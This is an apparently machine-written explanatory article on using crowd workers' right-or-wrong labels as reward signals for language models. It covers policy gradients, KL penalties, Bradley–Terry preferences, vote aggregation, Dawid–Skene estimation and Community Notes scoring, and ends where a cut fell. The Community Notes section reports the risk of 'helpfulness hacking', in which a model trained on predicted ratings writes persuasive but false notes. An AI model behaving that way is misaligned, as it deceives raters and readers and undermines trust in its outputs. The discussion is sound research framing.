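# Crowd-sourced correctness judgments as a reward signal for training language models

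## Correctness labels and preference comparisons as rewards

Crowd-sourced correctness judgments are labels from people outside a language model's development team that mark the model's output as right or wrong. These crowd workers may be paid or volunteers, and they usually have no expert training in the task. Workers judge each output, or a marked part of it, on its own. Developers can combine several workers' labels into one number and use it as a reward, the quantity that training increases. Most training on human judgment instead uses preference comparisons, in which a person sees two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks the best one.

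Correctness labels and preference comparisons both enter the same training procedure as numbers, but those numbers carry different information.

### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output y gives the probability of that output for the prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this assignment of probabilities to outputs is called a policy, written π(y | x). Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters.

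The basic method is the policy gradient: sample some outputs, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the version with a baseline, which for whole outputs comes to

gradient = average over sampled outputs of (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here R is the reward for output y, b is the baseline (often the average reward for that prompt), and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. The difference R − b is called the advantage. If a policy answers a question correctly one time in four, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, each right answer is made more probable with weight 0.75, and each wrong answer is made less probable with weight 0.25.

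Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own outputs is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. Subtracting the baseline does reduce noise, which is a particular problem with right-or-wrong rewards because, as Lambert points out, estimates vary more when the samples are zeros and ones than when they cluster closely.

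Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds a limit on how far each update can go. Sampling outputs is expensive, so developers want to take several steps on the same batch, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between an output's probability now and its probability when the model sampled it, and maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

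where A is the advantage and clip holds the ratio within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a good output stops pulling on the parameters once it is 1.2 times as probable as it was at sampling; a bad one stops pushing once it has fallen to 0.8 times. In practice PPO works token by token, and it takes its baseline from a second network, the value function, which predicts the reward still to come. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later relative that is popular for reasoning tasks, drops that network. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

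Clipping limits single steps, but many small steps can still carry the policy a long way. Lambert lists what over-optimised models produce: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to a wildly wrong answer. The usual protection is a penalty for leaving the starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2 by training on the modified reward

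R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

in which r is the original score, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an output ten times as probable as it was and β is 0.1, the output loses about 0.23 of its reward. Averaged over outputs, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the outputs varied and partly to keep the policy where the learned reward was still valid. In their style tasks it had a further job, since they asked people to judge style alone and relied on the penalty for coherence.

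This penalised problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses as the starting point for a training method of its own:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the ideal result of training is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Real training only approximates this, but the formula gives the ideal result for a given kind of reward.

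### Preference comparisons and the missing zero

Preference-based reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its scores r from comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chosen with a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, which a model learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. A reward model (a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number) learned to predict which output in each pair they preferred. OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty.

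The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model predicts that people will prefer one response to another with probability 0.5 if their scores are equal, 0.73 if its score is higher by 1, and 0.95 if its score is higher by 3. Fitting the model means choosing parameters that minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all judged pairs.

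The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a constant c to both has no effect: (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. The predicted probability that people choose A is 73% for scores of 2 and 1, and also for scores of −8 and −9. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare outputs for the same prompt. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point, and no number of comparisons between two answers can show that both are wrong.

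Developers set the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. The shift is the same for every prompt, so it does not identify the prompts on which every sampled answer is false.

Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, but this alone does not make the model trained on them worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that two reward functions which differ only by a per-prompt constant have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. In the exact solution, the constant multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by Z(x). The level of the scores does matter for other uses, such as withholding an answer that is probably wrong or finding prompts on which the model fails altogether.

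For training, the more important difference is in the gaps between scores. Suppose two answers to a factual question are both false, and 73% of people prefer the more fluent one. The fitted scores differ by 1. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the fluent answer over the clumsy one by e², or about 7.4. This does little harm if the model also produces a correct answer that people reliably prefer, but if it rarely does, the reward mostly affects which false answer the model gives.

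Comparisons became the standard for a reason that Ziegler and colleagues give in a footnote. In early experiments, people found it hard to make consistent fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful as absolute scores. This is a sound objection to scoring an essay out of 100, but it applies much less to asking whether an answer is right, because a yes-or-no judgment requires no fine distinctions.

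Comparisons do not guarantee agreement either. When the same researchers chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other more often, about 73% of the time, but their task and form of question were different, so the figures are not directly comparable.

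A comparison also mixes correctness with everything else that people notice. It still carries some information about correctness. By the contractors' ratings, InstructGPT made up facts less often than the untuned GPT-3 on tasks where the prompt supplied the information. For these ratings, contractors answered yes-or-no questions about individual outputs, including whether the output made up facts. OpenAI used these answers to evaluate its models, but trained the reward model only on preference rankings.

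### Right-or-wrong labels as the reward

The alternative is to use a worker's verdict directly as the reward, with no model of human judgment in between. The worker labels an output, the label becomes R (1 for right, 0 for wrong, or +1 and −1), and the policy gradient uses R unchanged. This takes a lot of labour, because every output used in training needs a label. Ziegler and colleagues ran their policy training over 2 million sampled outputs, but they had 5,000 human labels for the style tasks and 60,000 for summaries.

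The indirect form closes that gap with a classifier. Workers label a sample of outputs, a model learns to predict the label, and its prediction becomes the reward for outputs that no person has seen. If s is the model's raw score for an output, p = sigmoid(s) is its estimate of the probability that the output is right. For a label z of 1 or 0, training minimises

−[ z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p) ]

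Lambert calls reward models trained on correctness labels outcome reward models. Each example has its own label, so training does not need a second output for the same prompt. The loss resembles the Bradley–Terry loss, but it applies the sigmoid to a single score instead of the difference between two, so training determines the absolute level of the scores as well as the differences between them. Some versions predict correctness at every token, and a related type, the process reward model, scores each step of a solution.

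| Scores of A and B | Preference model: chance that people choose A | Classifier: chance that A is right, that B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.88, 0.73 |
| −8 and −9 | 0.73 | 0.0003, 0.0001 |

Whether a reward model's scores have a fixed zero point depends more on the loss than on the labels. A developer can take right-or-wrong labels, pair each right answer with a wrong one and train on the pairs. As Lambert notes, the result is still a Bradley–Terry model, so its scores have no fixed zero point.

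Ziegler and colleagues tested how much worse training on a learned reward is than training on the true one. They defined the true reward as the output of a classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews, and simulated a labeler who always chose the text that scored higher. After 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, training on the learned reward model did nearly as well as training on the true reward. This is close to a best case, because real crowds make mistakes and the simulated labeler never did. The learned reward was also a model of comparisons, though the tradeoff between labeling effort and performance is the same for a classifier of correctness.

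A learned reward also becomes less reliable during training, because the policy's outputs grow less like the ones the reward was trained on. On the Reddit summaries, people preferred a policy trained with labels collected throughout training 71% of the time over one trained only with labels on the original model's outputs. On the style tasks, the fresh labels made no clear difference.

The exact solution also shows what a correctness label leaves out. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time on some prompt, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the weight of every right answer by e², which makes the model right about 65% of the time. But it keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among right answers, whatever their style. If a curt right answer was twice as probable as a courteous one, it still is. The same holds among wrong answers, even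 if one reads much better than another.

Correctness labels work well for ties, because two right answers get the same reward. With preference comparisons, a tie shows up only when many people compare the same two answers and split evenly, and the split looks the same whether both answers are right or both are wrong.

Degrees of quality are hard to capture with either correctness labels or preference comparisons. A single label treats one wrong date and a wholly invented biography the same, unless workers label each part of an output separately, which yields a dense reward, given after each part rather than only at the end. Averaging several workers' labels produces intermediate values, but an average of 0.6 reflects disagreement among the workers, not necessarily an answer that is 60% right. Bradley–Terry scores from preference comparisons have a similar defect, because a trivial difference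 that everyone notices produces a wider gap than a serious one that most people miss. Some developers also ask how strongly people prefer the winner and add this to the loss as a margin. Meta did so for Llama 2 but, according to Lambert, removed the term for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank at larger scale.

GRPO makes correctness labels partly relative, because it compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the right answer gets a positive advantage. If all four are wrong, the average and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from that prompt (apart from the effect of any KL penalty), even though the labels are correct. A preference model would still rank the wrong answers and so give the model something to learn from, but whether this helps depends on whether it favours answers that are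 closer to the truth or only better written.

Developers can use correctness labels to replace preference comparisons or to supplement them. If the labels replace preferences, only the penalty constrains tone, length and tact, which is reasonable for short factual answers but risky for a general assistant. The simplest way to combine the two signals is a weighted sum, r = r_preference + w · r_correct, where the weight determines which answer scores higher when the signals disagree. If a charming wrong answer has a preference score of 3 and a plain right one has 1, a correctness bonus of 1 still leaves the wrong answer ahead by 3 to 2. The bonus has to exceed 2 to reverse the order. Bradley–Terry scores have no upper bound, so no fixed weight guarantees that the right answer scores higher on every prompt. A developer can instead use preferences only to rank answers judged correct, or train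 on the two signals in separate stages.

### Human verdicts and automatic checks

Researchers call a correctness reward verifiable if a program can do the checking instead of a person. The program compares a final answer with a known one, or runs a unit test (a small program that checks whether code behaves as specified), and returns 1 or 0. The policy gradient uses this number exactly as it uses a worker's label. A program can check millions of outputs cheaply and gives the same result each time, but it checks only the property that someone wrote into it. People are slower, and their errors vary from one worker to the next, but they can judge things for which nobody has written a test.

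Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty, whereas many systems that train reasoning on verifiable rewards have stopped using it. One plausible reason is that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy drifts, while a unit test does not. A classifier fitted to crowd labels is a learned estimate like any other reward model, so the case for the penalty still applies to it.

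As of 2026, automatic checks exist for mathematics problems with a known final answer, code with tests, proofs written in a formal language, database queries with reference results, and instructions with a countable requirement such as a word limit. Each check needs an answer key, tests or a formal statement prepared in advance, usually by people. Each also covers only part of what a reader would mean by "correct". For example, a check that compares only final answers passes a solution that reached the right answer through faulty steps.

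Human verdicts remain necessary where no answer key exists, as when judging whether a translation keeps the meaning of its source, which sentence of a long answer is false, whether an argument in ordinary prose holds, or whether code does what a user vaguely asked for. Developers increasingly prompt another language model to judge some of these tasks. This saves labour, but the model's verdict is neither a human verdict nor the result of a fixed test, and according to Lambert's summary, such judges tend to trail ordinary reward models on the benchmarks built to evaluate them. People who can judge these tasks themselves are also still needed to check how often the model is right.

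## Collecting labels from many workers and combining them

The meaning of a correctness label depends on what the worker looked at and which question they answered. Developers decide both before labelling starts, and no formula for combining labels can fix a bad choice afterwards.

### The item, the question and the evidence

A worker can judge a whole answer, a sentence, a line of code or one step of a calculation. Whole-answer verdicts are cheap and fit the single reward R that the policy gradient uses, but a "wrong" on a ten-sentence answer does not show which sentence is false. Longer answers are also more likely to be marked wrong. If each sentence is true with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, a ten-sentence answer is free of errors about 60% of the time and a thirty-sentence answer about 21%. Training on such labels therefore favours short answers. Judging smaller units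 avoids this problem, but workers then need rules for cases such as a sentence that makes no claim, or a valid step that builds on an earlier mistake.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the unit. Birdwatch, now called Community Notes on X, was a Twitter programme that let users attach corrective notes to misleading tweets and rate one another's notes. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) surveyed 15,935 Twitter users in April 2022, asking whether a tweet was accurate and whether they agreed with a short summary of its main claim. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.45, and it fell to 0.29 among people who had seen a note. Seeing a note made people about 26% less likely to agree with the claim, but had no substantial or statistically significant effect on their answers to the accuracy question. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some people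 call a tweet accurate because it expresses a larger truth, even after they accept that its factual claim is false. Even if that explanation is wrong, it is safer to ask workers "Is the date in this sentence right?" than "Is this response accurate?"

Showing people evidence also changes their answers. In the same survey, people who saw a note were 36% less likely to say they were "not sure" whether they agreed with the tweet. A worker with a source document can check a claim instead of trying to remember the facts. But every worker then depends on the same document, so if it is out of date, they will all make the same mistake.

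An "unsure" button lets workers say when they cannot tell whether an output is correct. Without it they have to guess, and the data does not distinguish a guess from a considered judgment. But if workers are paid per item, pressing "unsure" is also the quickest way to finish a hard one. A developer who discards the unsure answers may end up with a training set of easy items, which is a poor guide to the outputs where the policy most needs correction.

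### Screening, gold questions and pay

Screening decides who gets to label. Twitter required its first Birdwatch contributors to have a verified American phone number, two-factor authentication and a year without rule violations. Those conditions keep out fake accounts but do not measure skill. OpenAI's screening test for the InstructGPT contractors did assess skill. However, people who pass such tests tend to judge as the test's writers do, so a developer who wanted outside opinions may get opinions the company already holds.

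The developer can keep testing workers during the work by mixing in gold questions, which are items with known labels, and counting how many each worker gets right. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, a worker who guesses at random passes about 5% of the time, and a worker of reliability 0.9 passes 93% of the time. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 16, the guesser's chance falls to 0.6% and the good worker's rises to 96%. The developer pays for each of these answers but learns nothing new from them about the model's outputs.

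The gold set needs enough wrong outputs. If 90% of its outputs are correct, a worker who clicks "correct" every time scores 90% without reading anything. Gold items also tend to be clear cases, because the developer has to be certain of the label, so workers' accuracy on them overstates their accuracy on hard items. Workers who see the same gold items repeatedly also learn to recognise them.

Paying workers per item encourages them to work quickly, while paying by the hour encourages them to work slowly. Volunteers cost nothing but choose which items to label, so some items get many more labels than others. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that a Community Note generally needs at least 10 ratings before X will show it as helpful. Over four weeks in June 2026, 54% of the notes still marked "needs more ratings" had fewer than 10.

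### Workers who ask a chatbot

Per-item pay also gives workers a reason to hand the task to a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how many did so on one task. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They expected each summary to take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour, but a worker who finished in one minute with ChatGPT would have earned $60 an hour.

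Forty-four workers supplied 46 distinct summaries around 1 June 2023. Ready-made detectors did badly on this kind of text, so Veselovsky and colleagues trained their own. GPTZero, for example, caught six of ten summaries that they had made with ChatGPT. They trained their detector on human summaries from an earlier run of the same task and on summaries that ChatGPT wrote when given the task's instructions. The detector was right 99% of the time on held-out summaries, and 97% of the time when the abstracts were also new to it.

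The detector classed 21 of the 46 summaries as artificial when the cut-off was a probability of 50%, and 15 when it was 98%. The headline range of 33–46% comes from these two counts. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% intervals are wider, running from 20% to 45% for the strict cut-off and from 31% to 61% for the loose one. Keystroke records gave some independent support. Five workers typed everything, and at the strict cut-off the detector classed all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, it classed 10 as artificial.

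The figure is from 2023 and comes from a writing task chosen partly because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. It does not show how many workers now consult a chatbot before clicking "correct" or "wrong". Chatbot use is harder to detect in such judgments because a click leaves no text to classify. A log may show that the worker copied the item, but someone who pastes a claim into a search engine to check it leaves the same trace. Gold questions do not help much either, since a good chatbot will answer them correctly. The chatbot's verdicts may even be more accurate than the worker's own, but they are no longer separate human verdicts. If the chatbot resembles the model in training, it may approve the mistakes that the labels are supposed to catch.

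### Majority vote

The simplest aggregation rule takes the label that most workers gave. Suppose three workers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such workers, this rises to 83.7%. If workers are each right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single worker. For example, three workers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

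When workers differ in reliability, majority voting can also be less accurate than the best worker alone. If one worker is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time.

Collecting extra labels for one item also leaves less money for labeling others. If workers are right 70% of the time, a budget of 3,000 labels can cover 3,000 items with 30% of the labels wrong, 1,000 items with about 22% wrong (three votes each), or 600 items with about 16% wrong (five votes each). Single labels are often better for training a classifier on the whole set, because random mistakes partly cancel across items. A rough measure of the information in the set is the number of items times (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy of the final labels. This gives 480 for single labels, 323 for three votes per item and 272 for five.

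Repeated labels are worth buying when the label itself serves as the reward for that output, or when the item belongs to a test set, because each labeling error then directly affects the reward or the test result. They are also worth buying when outputs are expensive to produce. Some items must go to more than one worker if the developer wants to estimate workers' reliability by comparing their labels.

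### Weighting workers by reliability

If the developer knows each worker's reliability, Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine their labels. Start with the odds that the output is right before anyone has looked at it. A worker of reliability p says "correct" with probability p if the output is right and 1 − p if it is wrong, so that label multiplies the odds by p / (1 − p). The label "wrong" multiplies them by (1 − p) / p. If the mistakes are independent, the factors for different workers simply multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

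log-odds that the output is right = prior log-odds + Σ s_i · log [ p_i / (1 − p_i) ]

where s_i is +1 if worker i says "correct" and −1 if worker i says "wrong". This is a vote in which each worker's weight is the log-odds of being right. The weight is 2.20 for a reliability of 0.9, 0.41 for 0.6, and zero for 0.5, so a pure guesser has no influence. A worker who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which turns that worker's labels into useful evidence for the opposite verdict.

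Suppose one worker of reliability 0.9 labels an output "correct", two workers of reliability 0.6 label it "wrong", and the starting odds are even. The first label multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the others multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The final odds are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, so the output has a 0.8 probability of being correct, although the majority labeled it wrong.

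The prior, which a majority vote can't take into account, can matter as much as the votes. If the policy gets only one such question in five right, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and the same three labels leave the probability at exactly 0.5.

The developer can round the probability to a label of 1 or 0, or keep it as is, since the classifier loss from the previous section accepts fractional labels. A label of z = 0.8 pulls the classifier toward "right" less strongly than a label of 1. An experiment on lines of code, covered in a later section, weights its workers by log-odds.

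### Estimating reliability from the labels alone

Usually nobody knows the workers' reliability, and gold questions give only a rough estimate. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reliabilities and true labels together. The difficulty is circular: with the true labels one could count each worker's mistakes, and with the mistake rates one could infer the true labels. The Dawid–Skene procedure starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations until the numbers stop changing. (It is an early case of what statisticians call the expectation–maximisation, or EM, algorithm.)

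Suppose workers A, B and C all label the same 100 items. All three agree on 45. A is the only one to disagree on 13 items, B on 21 and C on 21. For simplicity, we assume that each worker has a single reliability and that right and wrong outputs are equally common.

1. Treat the majority label as the truth. A matches it on 87 items, B and C on 79 each, so the first estimates are 0.87, 0.79 and 0.79.
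2. Apply Bayes' rule to each item with these numbers. Where A stands alone, the odds in favour of A's label are (0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.79/0.21)² = 0.47, which is a probability of 0.32. The majority still wins, but it no longer counts as certain.
3. Estimate the reliabilities again, counting each label by its probability of being right. On the 13 disputed items A now scores 0.32 each instead of nothing. On items where everyone agreed the score drops slightly below 1. The new estimates are about 0.85 for A and 0.74 for B and C.

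In the next round, the probability of A's lone label rises to 0.41. It passes 0.5 in the seventh round, and the numbers eventually settle at the following values.

| Pattern | Items | Majority label right, first round | Majority label right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 45 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A against B and C | 13 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| B against A and C | 21 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| C against A and B | 21 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

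The final reliability estimates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The example uses the average counts that workers with exactly those reliabilities would produce, so the procedure has recovered the true reliabilities without using any true labels. Its labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the majority vote. Real counts vary around their averages, and the estimates can be far off when each worker labels few items.

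The full model estimates two rates for each worker: how often they click "correct" on right outputs, and how often they do so on wrong ones. For a worker who always clicks "correct", both rates are 100%, so their click multiplies the odds that an output is right by 1 and has no effect. A single reliability figure would overrate this worker when most outputs are right. The full model also estimates the proportion of outputs that are right.

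The model fits the workers' labels equally well if we reverse every inferred label and treat every worker as mostly mistaken instead of mostly reliable. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the solution in which most workers are better than chance. A few gold questions can directly determine which solution is correct.

### Mistakes that workers share

The accuracy figures for all these rules depend on workers making mistakes independently of one another for a given true label, a condition that crowds easily violate.

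Suppose three workers all click whatever the same chatbot recommends, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time. Their three labels amount to one label that is right 70% of the time, whereas a majority vote of three independent workers with the same accuracy would be right 78.4% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule as though the labels were independent multiplies the odds by 7/3 three times and gives a 93% probability that the label is correct.

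Popular misconceptions do more damage. If workers are right 90% of the time on ordinary items, but only 20% of the time on the one item in ten that involves a widespread false belief, their average reliability is 83%. On the misconception items, a majority of five is right about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single worker, so extra workers make the label worse. All five agree on the false verdict about a third of the time, and the log-odds rule then gives odds of roughly 2,800 to 1 in its favour.

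Dawid–Skene estimation has the same problem, because it identifies good workers by their agreement with others. If a worker who is never wrong joined this crowd, she would match the majority of the other five on about 90% of items, while an ordinary worker matches it on about 88%. Their estimated accuracies would be nearly the same after the first round, and she would get far too little weight to overturn the others on the misconception items.

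More labels from the same kind of worker will not correct mistakes that the workers share. The developer needs information from outside the crowd's shared belief, such as a source to consult, gold questions that include known misconceptions, or workers who make different mistakes. Any errors that remain in the combined labels become part of the reward.

### Community Notes and agreement across camps

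People on the same side of a political disagreement tend to accept the same dubious claims, so they often make the same mistakes. Birdwatch first showed a note to the public if at least 84% of the note's ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group of like-minded raters could get a note shown. Wojcik and colleagues replaced this rule with one based on agreement between people who usually disagree.

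The new rule fits a model to the whole table of ratings, with 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful and i_u is the rater's leniency. The factors f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale estimated from the ratings, which in practice largely tracks political viewpoint. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note's intercept i_n is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's score.

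Consider an idealised case in which μ is 0.2 and all raters are equally lenient. Ninety raters at position +1 rate a note helpful, and ten at −1 rate it unhelpful. The note has 90% support, so it would have passed the old rule. The model can fit these ratings with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.3, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. If both groups had rated the note helpful, the fit would be f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.8. A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to count as helpful, so this note passes only in the second case.

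The fitting procedure minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large parameters:

Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15 (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 (‖f_u‖² + ‖f_n‖²)

The model penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it attributes patterns in the ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high intercept only when raters with different viewpoints like it. Notes with an intercept of −0.08 or below count as not helpful, and those between that and the cut-off for helpful need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same coefficients and cut-offs for the core model. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), which tests the rule on simulated raters, adds the condition that the note's factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

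Birdwatch fitted the model twice. Between the two fits, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had scored badly. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. They are a crude form of reliability weighting, in which a rater counts fully or not at all. The model has nothing like a log-odds weight for the remaining raters. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that it gives everyone equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

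Wojcik and colleagues, all at Twitter, compared the two rules in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the new kind of rule were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. But the team had also used this survey to choose its algorithm, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. The April 2022 survey was less prone to this bias and found a 26% reduction, though it did not include the old rule.

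Raters in this system judge helpfulness, of which correctness is only one part. They can mark down a true note because it is rude, badly sourced or irrelevant, and they can rate a false note highly if it sounds fair to both sides. X has given correctness some separate weight. Raters can choose "Incorrect" as a reason for their rating, and according to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the scoring documentation, a note must meet a higher standard if that reason is "surprisingly popular" among raters who would not normally be expected to choose it, and is blocked entirely if the signal is strong enough.

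### Training note writers on the ratings

These ratings are public and plentiful, which makes them an obvious candidate for a reward. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed using the ratings to train language models that write notes. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. In their plan, people and models both write notes, but only people rate them.

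A reward model would first predict how various types of rater would rate a new note. The system would then combine these predictions into an expected intercept i_n and use it as the note writer's reward. Predicting the ratings separately keeps the structure of the scoring rule, so a note that one camp loves and the other dislikes gets a low reward even if its average rating is high.

Li and colleagues call the main danger "helpfulness hacking", in which a model that maximises predicted helpfulness may learn to write notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and false. More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making falsehoods harder for raters to spot. Agreement between political opponents offers no protection if the same note fools both. Li and colleagues suggest tools to help raters check claims, including a debate in which one model argues against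 the note and another defends it. They also worry that models may settle on one inoffensive style as the safest way to a high intercept, so they propose an extra reward for notes that try something new. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no training run.

As of October 2026, no published note writer appears to have been trained with this reward. The closest systems use feedback in other ways. X lets outside developers submit AI-written notes and uses only human ratings to decide which ones to show widely. A writer's daily quota depends partly on its record, measured as helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all notes written. This rewards developers whose systems do well, but the ratings do not directly adjust any model's parameters. *Better with Experience* (2026) describes an agent for health-related notes that stores past corrections and retrieves them when it processes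 a new post.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the term "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but for a different signal, citations. It describes a model trained with GRPO to predict which of two scientific works was better received. Citations provide a kind of pairwise preference signal, but papers can attract them for many reasons besides being correct.

### The same tools for preference labels

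A preference comparison is also a two-way label, "A is better" or "B is better", so the same voting rules apply. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used one of them, the Spectral Meta-Learner, in reinforcement learning. This existing method estimates workers' reliability in one calculation instead of many rounds.

In the Dawid–Skene example, each worker's accuracy can be calculated from how often pairs of workers agree. If labels are coded as +1 and −1, both are equally common, and workers make mistakes independently, the average product of two workers' labels is (2p_1 − 1)(2p_2 − 1), where p_1 and p_2 are their accuracies. A and B agreed on 66% of items, so their average product is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. The average is also 0.32 for A and C, and 0.16 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p_A − 1)² = 0.64, so p_A is 0.9. The spectral method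 does this for a whole crowd at once by taking the main eigenvector of the matrix of covariances between workers and using its entries as voting weights.

Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who compared clips of simulated robots walking and running. The crowds had 7, 11 or 15 members, whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, and its advantage was largest when members differed widely in reliability. The improvement was usually between 0 and 4 percentage points. In a crowd of 15 where it was near 4 points, robots trained on the weighted labels did better on all three tasks than those trained on majority labels, but there was little to gain in a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate.

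All the crowd members were simulated, and their mistakes were drawn separately at random, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when members share misconceptions. The method also required every member to label every pair, which few crowdsourcing projects can afford. The method was not tested on language models in this work, although nothing in the voting rule is specific to robots.

People can also disagree about preferences without anyone being mistaken. Chhan and colleagues assume that most of the crowd shares one idea of good behaviour, but they also tested a crowd with two different goals. Eleven simulated members wanted a hopping robot to move forward, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights clearly separated the two groups. Later, the robot did both well, the groups stopped disagreeing about the clips, and the weights no longer distinguished them.

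When workers split 60–40 on whether a factual claim is correct, it makes sense to treat the disagreement as noise, because the label has only one right value. On a question of taste, the split itself may be worth keeping. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) keeps it by having the reward model learn a probability for each category of preference. A Bayesian step updates those probabilities as preferences shift, and the language model trains on the expected reward.

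## Translations scored one at a time or compared in pairs

Developers who train on preference comparisons, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, usually assume that people compare two outputs more reliably than they score one. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested this assumption on machine translation in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They collected scores and pairwise comparisons for the same translations and trained a model on each type of judgment.

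The judges were university students with fluent or native German and English. They scored translations from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"), which is close to judging correctness but not the same, because a clumsy translation can be bad even if it keeps the meaning. The instructions left each student to decide how much weight to give clumsiness and changes in meaning.

### The two rating tasks

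Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used 400 German passages from TED talks, each with two English translations, one from a general-purpose system and the other from a version of it adapted to TED talks. They picked pairs in which the translations were similar in length but differed widely in how closely they matched a human translation, so one of the two was usually better.

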